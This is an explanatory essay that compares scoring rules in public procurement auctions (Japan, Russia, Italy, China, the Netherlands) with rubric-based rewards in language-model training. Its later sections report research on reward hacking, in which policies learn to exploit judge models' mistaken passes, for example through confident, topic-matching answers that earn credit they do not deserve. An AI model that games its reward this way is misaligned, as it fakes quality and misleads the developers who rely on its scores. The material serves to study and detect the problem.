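Bids in Japan have gathered just above a price floor. Japanese ministries set an upper limit for each public works contract and, below it, an investigation price under which they doubt that a firm can do the job properly. Yamaki and Yabuki (2021), in *Concentration of Bid Prices Just Above the Standard Minimum Price*, describe the scoring rule:

score = technical points ÷ price

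Every firm starts with 100 technical points. It can earn 10 to 70 more, depending on the tender, for its record, its engineers and its plan. Since 2006, many tenders have offered another 30 points for meeting construction standards. A bid above the investigation price normally gets all 30, while a bid below it usually gets none.

If the investigation price is ¥180 million, a firm with 50 points for its record and plan gets 180 points in total for a bid just above that price, or one point per million yen. Just below it, the firm gets 150 points and would have to cut its bid to ¥150 million to get back to one point per million yen. Hardly any firm can afford that, so the best bid is just above the investigation price.

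Buyers publish the formula, so a firm only needs to reproduce the buyer's cost estimate to find the line. According to *About review of low bid price survey standard price in construction* (2019), the expressway company NEXCO EAST added up 97 percent of the direct construction cost, 90 percent of the costs of temporary works and site management, and 55 percent of general overheads. The result had to lie between 75 and 90 percent of the total, until the company raised the upper limit to 92 percent in July 2019. For a job with direct costs of ¥100 million, temporary works of ¥10 million, and ¥20 million each for site management and overheads, the formula gives 97 + 9 + 18 + 11 = ¥135 million, exactly 90 percent of the total.

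Yamaki and Yabuki examined civil engineering bids from the Kanto region, around Tokyo. The average bid was 9 percent above the investigation price in the 2008 fiscal year, but only 4 percent above it in 2013 and 2018. The standard deviation also fell, from 7.6 percent of the investigation price in 2008 to 5.5 percent in 2018.

They blame a shrinking market, in which firms cut their prices to the floor. The number of projects fell from 701 to 348 over the decade. But the government also raised the investigation price several times in those years, which would have narrowed the gap even if firms had not changed their prices.

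Firms seem to have responded to the floor itself. Yamaki and Yabuki found that bids were ¥6 million to ¥14 million higher after these increases than before, allowing for the size of the job, the number of bidders and the technical points. Costs alone would not explain why bids rose with the floor, although bids would naturally be somewhat close to it because it is based on a cost estimate. Collusion is a poor explanation, since a cartel would want prices near the upper limit.

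With prices so close together, technical points decide more of the contracts. The firm with the most technical points won 82 percent of contested tenders in 2018, compared with 54 or 66 percent in 2008 (the paper gives both figures). But firms' technical points had also become more alike, with their standard deviation falling from 19 to 9, so smaller differences in quality were deciding who won. Yamaki and Yabuki cite critics who complain that preparing a bid has become a guessing game about prices and that this discourages good engineers.

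Bids that cluster at one price can also tie. *Investigation on Risk Perception of Public Owner* (Watanabe and Watanabe, 2024) lists contracts awarded by lottery among the continuing problems of Japanese public works, though ties can have other causes.

A buyer can make the price floor harder to hit by randomizing it. Iwate Prefecture multiplies 80 percent of its planned price by a random factor between 0.99 and 1.01. For a planned price of ¥6.89 million, the floor falls between ¥5.46 million and ¥5.56 million. A firm that knows the planned price can still clear the floor by bidding ¥5.56 million. A lower bid may be eliminated, depending partly on the random factor.

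The Spanish evidence on fixed cut-offs is weaker. Ballesteros-Pérez and colleagues report from their review of tenders that most firms bid close to a cut-off they know in advance, but they give no counts. Their data set of 124 Spanish auctions cannot be used to test this, because every cut-off in it depended on the average bid.

### Bids at the reserve price

In Russian scoring auctions, some bids clustered at the top of the price range. In *Mechanism Choice in Scoring Auctions*, Andreyanov studied 3,228 comparable auctions with 9,806 bids, for services such as training, research, audits and technical design. He selected them from an archive of 46,387 contracts that public bodies awarded by scoring auction between 2011 and 2013. The buyer scored each bid's price by its percentage discount off the reserve price. Price counted for 80 or 55 percent of the total score, and quality for the rest.

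About 4.5 percent of the bids were exactly at the reserve price, so the firms that made them had given up all the points for price. The cluster was more pronounced when price had the lower weight.

An example shows why a firm might do this without colluding with anyone. Suppose a firm has a perfect quality score of 100 and expects its strongest rival to have a quality score of 60 and to offer a 20 percent discount:

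| Weight of price | Rival's total | Firm's total at the reserve price |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.55 × 20 + 0.45 × 60 = 38 | 0.45 × 100 = 45 |
| 80% | 0.80 × 20 + 0.20 × 60 = 28 | 0.20 × 100 = 20 |

When price counts for 55 percent of the score, the firm expects to win comfortably at the reserve price and would charge more if it could. At 80 percent, it needs a discount of over 10 percent to win.

Andreyanov proves that firms in a scoring auction can cluster at one price like this, because their total scores still differ. They would not do so in an auction decided by price alone, because any of them could beat the others by bidding slightly less.

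His model assumes that firms act independently, so it shows that this pattern can arise without collusion but does not rule collusion out. The counts alone cannot separate the possible explanations. A colluding partner that wanted to lose could bid the reserve price, and so could an honest firm whose costs were almost that high. About half of the auctions also had only two bidders, and a firm that expects little competition has less reason to offer a discount.

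### Quality marked in bands

Quality scores were much more concentrated than prices in the Russian data. About a quarter were between 99 and 100, because many buyers marked quality in bands with a top band that was easy to reach. In one training tender, quality points depended on how many people a firm had already taught and how long it had been in business:

| People taught | Points | Years in business | Points |
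|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 200 | 20 | Up to 3 | 10 |
| 201 to 500 | 30 | 4 to 7 | 20 |
| Over 500 | 60 | 8 to 10 | 30 |
| | | 11 or more | 40 |

A bidder gains 30 quality points once it has taught more than 500 people, but no further points for teaching another 5,000. If price counts for 55 percent of the score, those 30 points are worth as much as a discount of 24.5 percent of the reserve price.

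Most firms could not have deliberately reached these steps, because experience takes years to build. The cluster at the top mainly shows that the scale did not separate good firms from better ones. Other bands are easier to target. For example, a research tender gave 18 points for three qualified staff and 25 for four or more, so a firm with three could gain 7 points by adding a fourth, but no more by adding a fifth.

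### Yes-or-no marks in a rubric

A yes-or-no criterion is a scale with two bands. In the warfarin rubric, an answer earns all 10 points for one sentence saying that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding, and nothing if it almost makes that point. An answer that also explains which signs of bleeding to watch for and when to go to hospital earns the same 10.

Training doesn't reward a policy for exceeding the minimum that passes, although the policy, unlike a firm, saves no money by stopping there. Once all the answers in a group meet every criterion, they get the same score, even if some are much better than others and the judge makes no mistakes.

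### Why errors among the best answers matter most

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a reward does most harm when it misjudges the best answers. They start from a common training objective, the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. If β is the strength of that penalty and R is the reward, the policy that does best on this objective has a simple form:

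new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(R ÷ β)

The exponential shifts probability strongly towards the highest rewards. Suppose the original model's rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and β is 0.1. After training, 63 percent of the answers come from the original top tenth and less than 1 percent come from the bottom half, so mistakes in ranking the bottom half hardly matter.

For rewards spread this way, Zhang and colleagues prove that

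average true quality = ∫ g(u) × e^(u ÷ β) du ÷ (β × (e^(1 ÷ β) − 1)), with u running from 0 to 1

where g(u) is the true quality of an answer that gets reward u. With β at 0.1, the formula gives these results:

| How the reward ranks answers | Average quality after training, as a percentile of the original answers |
|---|---|
| Correctly | 90.0 |
| In reverse order within the worst half | 89.8 |
| In reverse order within the best half | 59.5 |

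In their own calculations, a reward that ranked only the top 10 percent correctly came close to the best possible result after moderate training.

The proof assumes that no two answers tie, so it doesn't cover most yes-or-no rubrics. But the formula for the new probabilities shows that training multiplies the probabilities of tied answers by the same factor. If a quarter of the answers get full marks, as a quarter of the Russian quality scores nearly did, even unlimited training would only bring the policy to the average of that quarter, the 87.5th percentile, because the policy would never learn to prefer the best answers within it.

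### Rubrics that separate excellent from very good

To rank the best answers, the writer of a rubric needs to see some, and a model that has not yet been trained rarely produces them. Zhang and colleagues therefore take answers from stronger models and use them to improve the rubric:

1. GPT-4.1 writes a first rubric from the prompt alone.
2. The current rubric scores a pool of answers from other models.
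3. GPT-4.1 compares the two highest-scoring answers and looks for what sets them apart.
4. It adds or revises criteria to reflect that difference.
5. The process repeats with the new rubric.

In one medical example, two strong answers about a patient with serious symptoms tied under the first rubric. GPT-4.1 added a criterion that the answer should call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, and only one of the two answers met it.

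The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a small open model, with GRPO and compared its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, the finished version of the same model. They refined the rubrics with answers from either Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite or the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in the last variant with 16 answers per prompt from a wider range of strong models:

| Rubrics used in training | Wins, general prompts | Wins, health | Wins, finance | HealthBench score |
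|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rubric only | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 0.300 |
| One pair from the weaker model | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 0.291 |
| One pair from the stronger model | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 0.316 |
| Four pairs from the stronger model | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 0.335 |
| Four pairs from varied strong models | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 0.351 |

The two rows with a single pair are the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the quality of the answers GPT-4.1 compared. In the rows with four pairs, GPT-4.1 also had more chances to revise the rubric, so some of the gain may come simply from revising more often.

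GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and decided the wins. Zhang and colleagues chose this so that differences in preference between the writer and the judge wouldn't blur the results, but it probably favors the refined rubrics. The HealthBench scores also rise, and they are a better check because physicians wrote those criteria. Training the model to imitate two Gemini 2.5 Pro answers per prompt gave win rates of 35.9 percent on general prompts and 25.8 percent on health prompts. That beat the first rubrics in both areas but did much worse than them in finance.

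Refinement made the rubrics somewhat better at ranking strong answers. On pairs of answers from the finished Qwen model, the first rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 40.3 percent of the time, and the rubrics refined with four pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 49.2 percent of the time. Ties count as wrong answers, so figures below 50 percent do not mean the rubrics did worse than chance. On pairs from the weaker base model, agreement rose from 66.2 to 68.9 percent. The fit with the theory isn't perfect, because the rubrics that gave the best training results agreed slightly less often on strong answers, at 47.9 percent.

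When training on health and finance ran longer, models with the first rubrics, or with rubrics refined on one pair, peaked early and then got worse on both wins and benchmark scores. Models with the repeatedly refined rubrics also got worse, but much later.

### Finer marks and length limits

The refined criteria are still yes-or-no, so refinement adds steps to the scale without making any of them smooth. A developer can do something similar by hand, for example by splitting the 10 points for the bleeding warning into 4 for mentioning the risk, 3 for the signs to watch for and 3 for saying when to get help. The policy then gains points by going beyond the bare warning, although it can still do only the minimum needed to pass each part.

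The judge could also give partial marks, as in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, but single marks are noisy, and this noise is a particular problem with GRPO. If four equally good answers get 0.79, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, and the policy learns from differences that aren't real. If the judge instead gave yes-or-no marks and all four answers passed, their advantages would all be 0 and the policy wouldn't learn from the noise.

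Gunjal and colleagues got better results from a single overall mark, but this supports finer marks only indirectly, because their method also let the judge decide how much each criterion should count.

Finer marks would not remove a hard limit such as "no more than 300 words". If the other criteria reward extra content, a policy can gain marks by using all 300 words, but it would lose all the marks for length if it wrote one more. We expect its answers to gather just under the limit, like the Japanese bids just above the investigation price. A penalty that grows with each extra word would remove the sudden drop in score, but the developer would then have to decide how many marks to deduct per word.

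## Quality points for promises that are not kept or are misjudged

The price in a bid is the amount the buyer will later pay, but quality points usually depend on a written description of something that doesn't exist yet. In the school-cleaning tender, 60 of the 100 points are for a cleaning plan and staff training. A firm can promise more than it will deliver, and honest markers can misjudge the promise. A corrupt official can also sell marks or write the criteria to suit one firm. The city may not discover these problems until months after the award, if ever.

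### Promises that cost nothing to make

If Bidder B promises to certify every cleaner but doesn't intend to, it can leave the €25,000 cost out of its price. It then scores 2.5 points more than a firm with otherwise equal costs that makes the same promise and means to keep it.

A penalty helps only if the firm expects to pay it. Breaking the promise saves €25,000, so a €50,000 penalty deters the firm only if the city catches it and collects the money more than half the time. Collecting can be hard. *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues, 2023) reports that Acea, the utility that supplies Rome with power and water, never enforced the penalties in its construction contracts because the Italian courts were so inefficient.

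Vague promises are even safer for the bidder. If B writes that supervisors will check classrooms "regularly", the city will struggle to show that one visit a term breaks the contract.

### Honest marking errors

Even if every firm is sincere, the highest score tends to go to a bid that the markers have overrated, so the buyer suffers a winner's curse instead of the bidder. Suppose five firms submit equally good cleaning plans, and one marker's errors have a standard deviation of 4 points. The highest mark will be about 4.7 points too high on average. If five people mark each plan independently and the city averages their marks, the excess falls to about 2.1 points.

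Averaging scores doesn't remove errors that the markers share, and the same is true of judge models. If all five markers overrate long plans, their average score for those plans will also be too high, and firms that notice will exploit this honest mistake by writing longer plans.

### What heavier quality weights bought in the Netherlands

Koning and van de Meerendonk (2014), in *The impact of scoring weights on price and quality outcomes*, examined whether quality points get buyers better quality in Dutch tenders for welfare-to-work contracts, under which private firms help unemployed and disabled people find jobs. Firms earned points for price and for three signs of quality: their reputation, a description of their methods, and the share of clients they expected to place in work. The weights changed over time while the broad groups of clients stayed similar, so the researchers could compare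 results under different weights.

Firms asked for higher prices when quality counted for more. An earlier version of the study (Koning and van de Meerendonk, 2012) found this especially among first-time bidders. More weight on reputation or methods also led to more clients finding work. The researchers do not list the promised placement rate among the criteria that had this effect.

That pattern makes sense, because a firm can raise a forecast by typing a larger number but needs years to build a reputation. The result for methods is more surprising, since methods were also described in writing. It suggests that evaluators could tell good plans from bad ones. Whether the extra jobs were worth the higher prices depends on what the government would pay for each placement.

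### When an evaluator sells marks

Burguet and Che (2004), in *Competitive procurement with corruption*, model bidding when the person who scores quality takes bribes. Two firms know each other's costs. Each submits a price and a quality, and secretly offers the evaluator a bribe, payable only if the firm wins. The evaluator can exaggerate a bid's quality by up to a fixed amount, m, and does so for the firm that offers the larger bribe if this is enough to make it win.

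It might seem that the more efficient firm would still win, because it can afford the larger bribe. But the contest works a bit like rock, paper, scissors. Take three bids of equal quality, with m worth €30,000:

| Bid | Price | Bribe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €100,000 | none |
| 2 | €120,000 | €20,000 |
| 3 | €140,000 | €40,000 |

Bid 2 beats Bid 1 because the evaluator's €30,000 of false quality outweighs the €20,000 difference in price. Bid 3 beats Bid 2 for the same reason. But Bid 3 loses to Bid 1 because it is €40,000 more expensive, and the false quality offsets only €30,000 of that. A weaker firm that chooses its combination of price and bribe at random can make it very expensive for the stronger firm to be sure of winning.

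Let Δ stand for the efficient firm's advantage in quality and cost, measured in money. If m is at most a third of Δ, the efficient firm always wins. Above that, it wins with probability

½ + Δ ÷ (6m)

Suppose two firms offer the same quality, one at a cost of €500,000 and the other at €560,000, so that Δ is €60,000. The formulas in the paper then give:

| Most the evaluator can add | Chance that the efficient firm wins | Average price | Efficient firm's average profit |
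|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | €560,000 | €60,000 |
| €15,000 | 100% | €545,000 | €45,000 |
| €60,000 | 67% | €647,000 | €53,000 |
| €120,000 | 58% | €768,000 | €82,000 |

A slightly corrupt evaluator saves the buyer money, because the efficient firm cuts its price so that a bribe can't beat it. With a more powerful evaluator, both firms charge much more. At €60,000, the average bribe is also €60,000, but the buyer pays about €87,000 more than with an honest evaluator. In the last row, even the efficient firm earns more than in an honest tender, so it has no reason to complain.

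The buyer can limit the damage by giving quality less weight. If it counts a quality point at 90 percent of its true value, false points also count for only 90 percent as much. The firm will offer somewhat less quality, but near the efficient level the buyer loses very little from a small reduction, because the last units of quality were worth barely more than they cost to supply.

The earlier example with a true value of €6,000 per quality point shows the size of the effect. Suppose the evaluator can add ten points. Burguet and Che also let the buyer add or subtract a fixed amount from one firm's score, and with the best such adjustment the winner earns a profit of twice the value of the false points:

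| Weight of a quality point | Quality offered | Value minus cost | Winner's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €6,000 | 150 points | €450,000 | €120,000 | €330,000 |
| €5,200 | 130 points | €442,000 | €104,000 | €338,000 |

The best weight here is €5,200, about 13 percent below the true value. In Che's 1993 model, the buyer should also underweight quality, but to reduce the profit that firms earn from private knowledge of their costs.

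The advice depends on which firms can corrupt the evaluator. Burguet and Che assume that both firms can bribe the evaluator on equal terms. Huang and Xia assume that the evaluator colludes with one particular firm, and they find that a buyer may do better to overstate the value of quality. A buyer that suspects bribery but doesn't know which kind can't be sure whether to raise or lower the weight on quality.

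### Criteria that only one firm can meet

An official who writes the criteria can favour a firm before any bids arrive, and honest markers will then give that firm the most points. Burguet and Che mention contracts steered by a few added lines that required equipment only one company made.

Chen (2024), in *Rigging the Scores*, looked for signs of this in public records of more than 300,000 procurement projects in one Chinese province from 2006 to January 2021. At least five randomly selected experts mark the bids in each scoring auction, which makes it harder to bribe them. The law also requires at least three bidders, and about 61 percent of the auctions had exactly three.

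A tender for organic fertilizer in 2013 shows how a rigged contest can look:

| Firm | Quality (70) | Price (30) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 68.4 | 29.9 | 98.3 |
| B | 21.2 | 30.0 | 51.2 |
| C | 17.2 | 29.5 | 46.7 |

The three prices were almost the same, but B and C got less than a third of the quality points. The official in charge later confessed to shaping the scoring rules for firms he was colluding with, and a court sentenced him to seven years in prison. Firm A admitted promising him 5 percent of the contract's value.

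Chen's test looks for the same pattern in tenders that no court has examined. It relies on the idea that extra points cost money, so a firm in a real contest has no reason to score far above what its strongest rival could be expected to reach. The test works roughly like this:

1. Collect the scores from similar tenders and estimate how they are distributed.
2. For each bidder, estimate the highest score it could have reached without making a loss.
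3. Compare the losers' estimates with what the winner's score would lead one to expect of real rivals.
4. If the losers fall far short, flag the tender.
5. Remove the flagged tenders, estimate the distribution again, and repeat until few new ones appear. Then test all the tenders against the final estimate.

The formula for step 2 is

highest affordable score = s + G(s) ÷ ((n − 1) × g(s))

where s is the bidder's actual score, n is the number of bidders, G(s) is the share of scores below s, and g(s) is the density of scores at s. If three firms bid and scores are spread evenly between 60 and 100, a firm that scored 80 could have reached 80 + 20 ÷ 2 = 90. In the fertilizer tender, a winning score of 98.3 implied rivals who could reach about 90.7 on average. The estimate for the actual losers was 53.9.

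Chen also used a second method, which estimates the share of rigged tenders in a whole group without classifying each one:

| Bidders | Tenders flagged | Flagged after correcting for the number of tests | Group estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tenders | 65% | 57% | 61% |
| Three | 70% | 62% | 71% |
| Four | 51% | 43% | 46% |
| Five | 48% | 38% | 27% |

The headline figure of 65 percent comes from the first column, whose lenient threshold would flag about one in ten clean tenders by chance, so 57 percent is the safer figure. The methods agree well for three bidders but poorly for five.

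A flagged tender doesn't look competitive, but that isn't proof of corruption. The bidders might have formed a cartel without an official's help. Chen thinks such cartels are unlikely to explain most cases, because 86 percent of the pairs of firms that ever met in a tender met only once or twice.

To check for tailored criteria more directly, Chen gave the documents of 500 randomly chosen tenders to five procurement experts, who did not know the bidders or the results. In a 2021 tender for security cameras, one expert noticed that the buyer wanted test reports that only one manufacturer could supply. The buyer also asked for two certificates instead of the usual three, perhaps because the favoured firm had only two.

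Experts found suspicious criteria in 91 percent of the tenders that the test had flagged and in 38 percent of those it had passed. The test therefore separates the two groups fairly well but misses many suspicious tenders. The 91 percent partly reflects how common such criteria were, since experts found them in 75 percent of all 500 tenders. The experts' opinions are not proof, because an odd requirement can have an innocent reason.

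Chen then simulated two remedies. In the first, anonymous experts review the criteria before publication and remove unnecessary ones. Prices in the rigged tenders fall by about 15 percent, quality rises by 4 percent, and the total score rises by nearly 10 percent. Chen (2025), the version published by the World Bank, reports the same gain in total score. About 70 percent of that gain comes from making the favoured firm compete, and the rest depends on the assumption that two more firms would bid.

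The second remedy raises the weight of price by 10 percentage points, much as Burguet and Che's model would suggest. In suspicious tenders, prices fall by 8 percent and the total score hardly changes. In clean tenders, firms cut quality by 6.5 percent and the total score falls by almost 4 percent. Raising the price weight makes every quality criterion count for less, including the useful ones, while a review can remove the criteria that don't belong and keep the rest.

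Investigations of officials had a weaker effect than either reform might have. After an investigation in a department, the share of suspicious tenders fell by about 6 percentage points in the third quarter, but the improvement didn't last.

A buyer can also help a firm by shifting points between legitimate criteria. Camboni and Valbonesi (2019), in *Incumbent and entrant bidding in scoring rule auctions*, studied 192 Italian tenders for canteen services from 2009 to 2013. The average discount off the reserve price was 2.4 percent when the existing supplier won and 6.7 percent when a new firm won. Quality had a similar overall weight in both groups, and the other recorded features of the contracts do not explain the gap.

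Camboni and Valbonesi show that this could happen if buyers gave more weight to the aspects of quality on which the existing supplier was strong, but they have no independent evidence of which tenders buyers tilted. Tenders won by the existing supplier also had fewer bidders, 2.1 on average against 3.5. And a school that likes its caterer may want to keep it for reasons unrelated to bribes.

### Scoring what a firm did last time

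A buyer can score firms on how well they did earlier jobs instead of on their promises. Acea tried this for work on its electricity grid after several deadly accidents. From 16 October 2007, its engineers checked building sites against a list of 136 items, such as the condition of machinery and the use of helmets, and marked each item they checked as pass or fail. A typical visit covered about 34 items.

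At first the contractors did not know that these marks would count. On 20 December 2007, Acea announced that it would stop choosing firms on price alone, and it held four more meetings over the next 13 months to explain the new rule:

score = 0.75 × (1 − price ÷ reserve price) + 0.25 × reputation index

The reputation index was the weighted share of items that a firm had passed in the previous 12 months, with weights from 2 to 10. A firm that raised its index from 25 to 90 percent gained as much as if it had cut its price by almost 22 percent of the reserve price. To make favouritism harder, Acea randomly chose which sites to inspect each week and drew the three inspectors at random from a pool of about 12.

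Before the announcement, contractors passed about 25 percent of the items inspected. The share rose above 80 percent before the first auction under the new rule and later settled at around 90 percent. The timing suggests that contractors responded to the coming reward, because two months of inspections alone had not produced a similar rise. Andreyanov and colleagues also used a statistical test to estimate when the trend broke, and the estimated date matched the first announcement.

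Contractors responded to the weights. Items with high weights went from the most likely to fail to the most likely to pass, and items that were quick to fix improved more. A firm that cared only about its index would behave this way, so it matters what happened to work that earned no points.

The inspections can't be used to check whether contractors neglected work outside the index, because all 136 items carried a weight. The best evidence comes from power cuts, which were not part of the index. The number and length of Acea's power cuts fell relative to those of other Italian utilities, while leaks in its water network, where the rules had not changed, did not improve relative to others. So contractors do not seem to have raised their scores by neglecting the grid, although a comparison based on one company can't rule out other causes.

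The improvement cost Acea little. After the announcement, firms initially offered discounts larger by 6 to 7 percent of the reserve price, probably because only a firm with a current contract could earn a good record. Discounts then returned to about their old level. For the auctions that used the new rule, Andreyanov and colleagues estimate an average winning discount of 26.8 percent, compared with 27.0 percent if the same firms had competed on price alone. In their model, the difference was small partly because firms made lower profits, since those with low costs now had to compete with firms that had better records.

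They value the shorter power cuts at €6.6 million a year and the safer sites at €3.5 million to €5.3 million. The safety figure is rough because it assumes a fixed ratio between small lapses and deaths. Even in their worst case, the scheme would have raised Acea's annual costs by only about €2.2 million.

Acea nevertheless dropped the rule in 2011, after about a year. Contractors had complained, and lawyers disagreed about whether a public buyer could score a firm's past performance instead of its bid. Inspections continued, and work could be suspended if inspectors found major problems. The pass rate stayed near 90 percent until the data end in 2017.

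European law still largely prevents buyers from scoring past performance, while US federal agencies have recorded it since the 1990s. In an earlier draft, Andreyanov and colleagues say that a past-performance system suits only buyers that hold many auctions for similar contracts. A firm cares about its record only if it expects another contract, so it is unclear whether reputation could discipline a language model.

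### Bids written by language models

Language models have made it much easier to write a convincing plan. Britain's guidance for central government, *PPN 017* (2025), allows firms to use AI in their bids and compares this to hiring a professional bid writer. Buyers may ask firms whether they used AI, but should not score the answer. Because a model can invent plausible facts, the guidance suggests extra checks where needed, such as site visits, clarification questions or presentations. It also tells buyers to expect more bids.

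Wilkinson (2026), in *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies*, reports that US agencies are inundated with AI-generated responses. According to a Transportation Department official, a government-wide effort is taking shape to deal with such responses to market research, which agencies do before they invite bids.

The bids may also become harder to tell apart. The trade publication Local Government Lawyer warns that firms feeding the same tender documents into similar tools could submit nearly identical answers, so buyers will need skilled evaluators and a scale that registers small differences. *When every proposal is good, what does the government evaluate next?* (2026), a commentary from the proposal-writing industry published by Federal News Network, argues that a good written proposal is becoming a minimum expectation and no longer gives a firm an advantage.

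If that is right, the effective weights change even though the buyer hasn't changed the stated ones. Suppose every firm in the cleaning tender now gets at least 36 of the 40 points for its plan. Bids can then differ by only 4 points on the plan, compared with 40 on price and 20 on training. The effective weight of price rises from 40 percent to 40 ÷ 64, or about 63 percent.

Asking bidders for more paperwork may not help much, because paperwork can be forged. *Contractor may have used AI to falsify payment dispute financial documents* (Robles, 2026) reports a US appeals board's finding. The board found only that AI may have been involved, and the dispute arose after the award, but a firm could forge evidence for a bid in the same way. A site visit or an inspection of earlier work is harder to fake.

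Buyers can use language models too. Sanchez-Graells argues in *Did you use AI to write this tender?* that this raises quite different policy questions from bidders using them. The law firm Ward Hadaway advises British authorities to disclose any use of AI in the tender documents, keep detailed records and leave critical judgements to qualified people. In the United States, no federal acquisition rule covers how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026). The FAR Council writes the federal purchasing rules.

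This is mostly advice and reporting, and none of it measures whether AI-written bids win more often or lead to worse work. But when a firm's model writes the plan and the buyer's model marks it, the firm has a clear incentive to try many drafts on a similar model before the deadline and submit the one that gets the highest mark.

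## How language models exploit rubric rewards in training

A policy in training tries many drafts and learns from the ones that score best. It learns from a wrong score as readily as from a correct one.

A wrong score can come from the judge or from the rubric. A judge may mark a criterion as met when it isn't, much as a marker may give points for a cleaning plan that never mentions the classrooms. Or the judge may apply every criterion correctly while the rubric leaves something out or has the wrong weights, as when the city overvalued Bidder B's certificates. A better judge makes fewer mistakes but doesn't correct the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues measured both problems in the same training runs.

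### One judge for training and three for checking

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts, with rubrics from the RubricHub collection. They trained it twice in each domain, changing only the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, an older, cheap OpenAI model, and the strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run.

Three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the policy's answers against the same rubrics. The policy never trained on their verdicts. Their reference score uses the same answers, criteria and weights as the training score, so any gap between the two scores comes from differences in the judges' verdicts.

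Before training, the strong judge agreed with the majority of the reference judges on 92 percent of verdicts in both domains. The weak judge agreed on 83 percent in medicine and 76 percent in science, and most of its mistakes favoured the policy. In science, 19.8 percent of its verdicts were wrong passes and 4.4 percent were wrong fails.

The reference judges are models too, so Mahmoud and colleagues compared them with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per domain. They used macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives passes and fails equal weight. The reference judges scored 79 to 81 out of 100 and the strong training judge scored 80, while the weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. This is a respectable result, since experts also disagree with one another, but all the models could still share mistakes that a reference score cannot reveal.

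### How much of the new credit is undeserved

A rising training score can mean that the answers are getting better, that the judge is making more mistakes in their favour, or both. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at what the policy had just learned to pass:

exploitation rate = weight of newly passed criteria that all three reference judges reject ÷ weight of all newly passed criteria

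A criterion is newly passed if the training judge passes it now but failed it 25 training steps earlier. If a policy's answers newly pass 100 equally weighted criteria between two checks, and all three reference judges reject 39 of those passes, the exploitation rate is 39 percent. A pass does not count as exploitation if the reference judges disagree about it, which makes the estimate conservative.

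| Training judge | Domain | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | rises from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | rises from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 15 to 21%, no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 19 to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, about two thirds of the new credit the policy gained in medicine and three quarters in science was undeserved. The rate was much lower with the strong judge, but the reference judges still rejected roughly a fifth of the new credit.

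The untrained policy met only about a quarter of its rubrics by weight, which helps explain why the starting rate was 39 percent even though the judge wrongly passed only 10 percent of medical criteria before training. When most criteria fail, wrong passes amounting to 10 percent of all verdicts can make up about a third of the passes.

The rate is also a share of new passes, so it can rise just because there are fewer genuine improvements left to make. The reference scores suggest that this partly explains the rise. With the weak judge in medicine, the reference score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450 while the training score kept climbing. The policy therefore kept most of what it had learned, but the later steps improved only its score from the weak judge.

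HealthBench offers a check with different rubrics and a different grader, GPT-4.1. These are the scores of the two medical policies on 1,000 of its conversations, as percentages:

| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 300 | 28.2 | 31.7 |
| 400 | 28.0 | 31.3 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain. (Mahmoud and colleagues report a loss of 25 percent, but it works out to 19 percent from the scores they list.) The other policy improved until about step 350 and then held steady.

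They trained each policy only once, so some of the difference between two runs could be chance. The pattern is more credible because it appeared in both domains and because *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same divergence in an 8-billion-parameter model. There, a stronger judge's score peaked near step 240 while the training judge's score rose to 72 percent.

### Three kinds of mistaken pass

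Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 mistaken passes. GPT-5.4 read the explanations that the judges had given and wrote one sentence on why each mistake happened, and a smaller model sorted the sentences into groups. Applied to the warfarin question, the three kinds of mistake would look like this:

| Kind of mistake | Share | What it would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion as the whole | 36.0% | The criterion asks for a warning about bleeding and the signs to watch for. The answer gives only the warning. |
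| Treating something implied as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | The criterion asks the answer to say that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding. The answer says to be careful with painkillers, and the judge fills in the reason. |
| Matching the topic or a related idea instead of the exact claim | 29.4% | The criterion asks for a safer painkiller. The answer recommends a heat pack. |

The most common mistake, a third of the total, was passing an answer that met only half of an "A and B" criterion.

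The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that checking answers against a rubric is inherently hard. They may be right, but both training judges come from OpenAI, and another company's model might make different kinds of errors.

A policy can exploit these mistakes without doing anything strange. An answer that mentions the right topics in a confident tone gives the judge something to match with almost every criterion. This makes the exploitation hard to spot by reading a few answers, because each looks like an ordinary attempt with some gaps.

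### A signal for when to stop

A developer who could see the reference score would stop training near its peak. But that takes three frontier models at every check, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a signal that needs no outside judge. Their self-internalization gap measures how far the policy's ordinary answers are from those it writes when it can see the rubric:

1. Show the policy the prompt and the rubric, and let it write ten answers.
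2. Compute the average log-probability that the policy gives to each token (a word or piece of a word) of those answers while it can see the rubric.
3. Compute the same average when it sees only the prompt.
4. Subtract the average with the rubric from the average without it, and average the result over 300 prompts.

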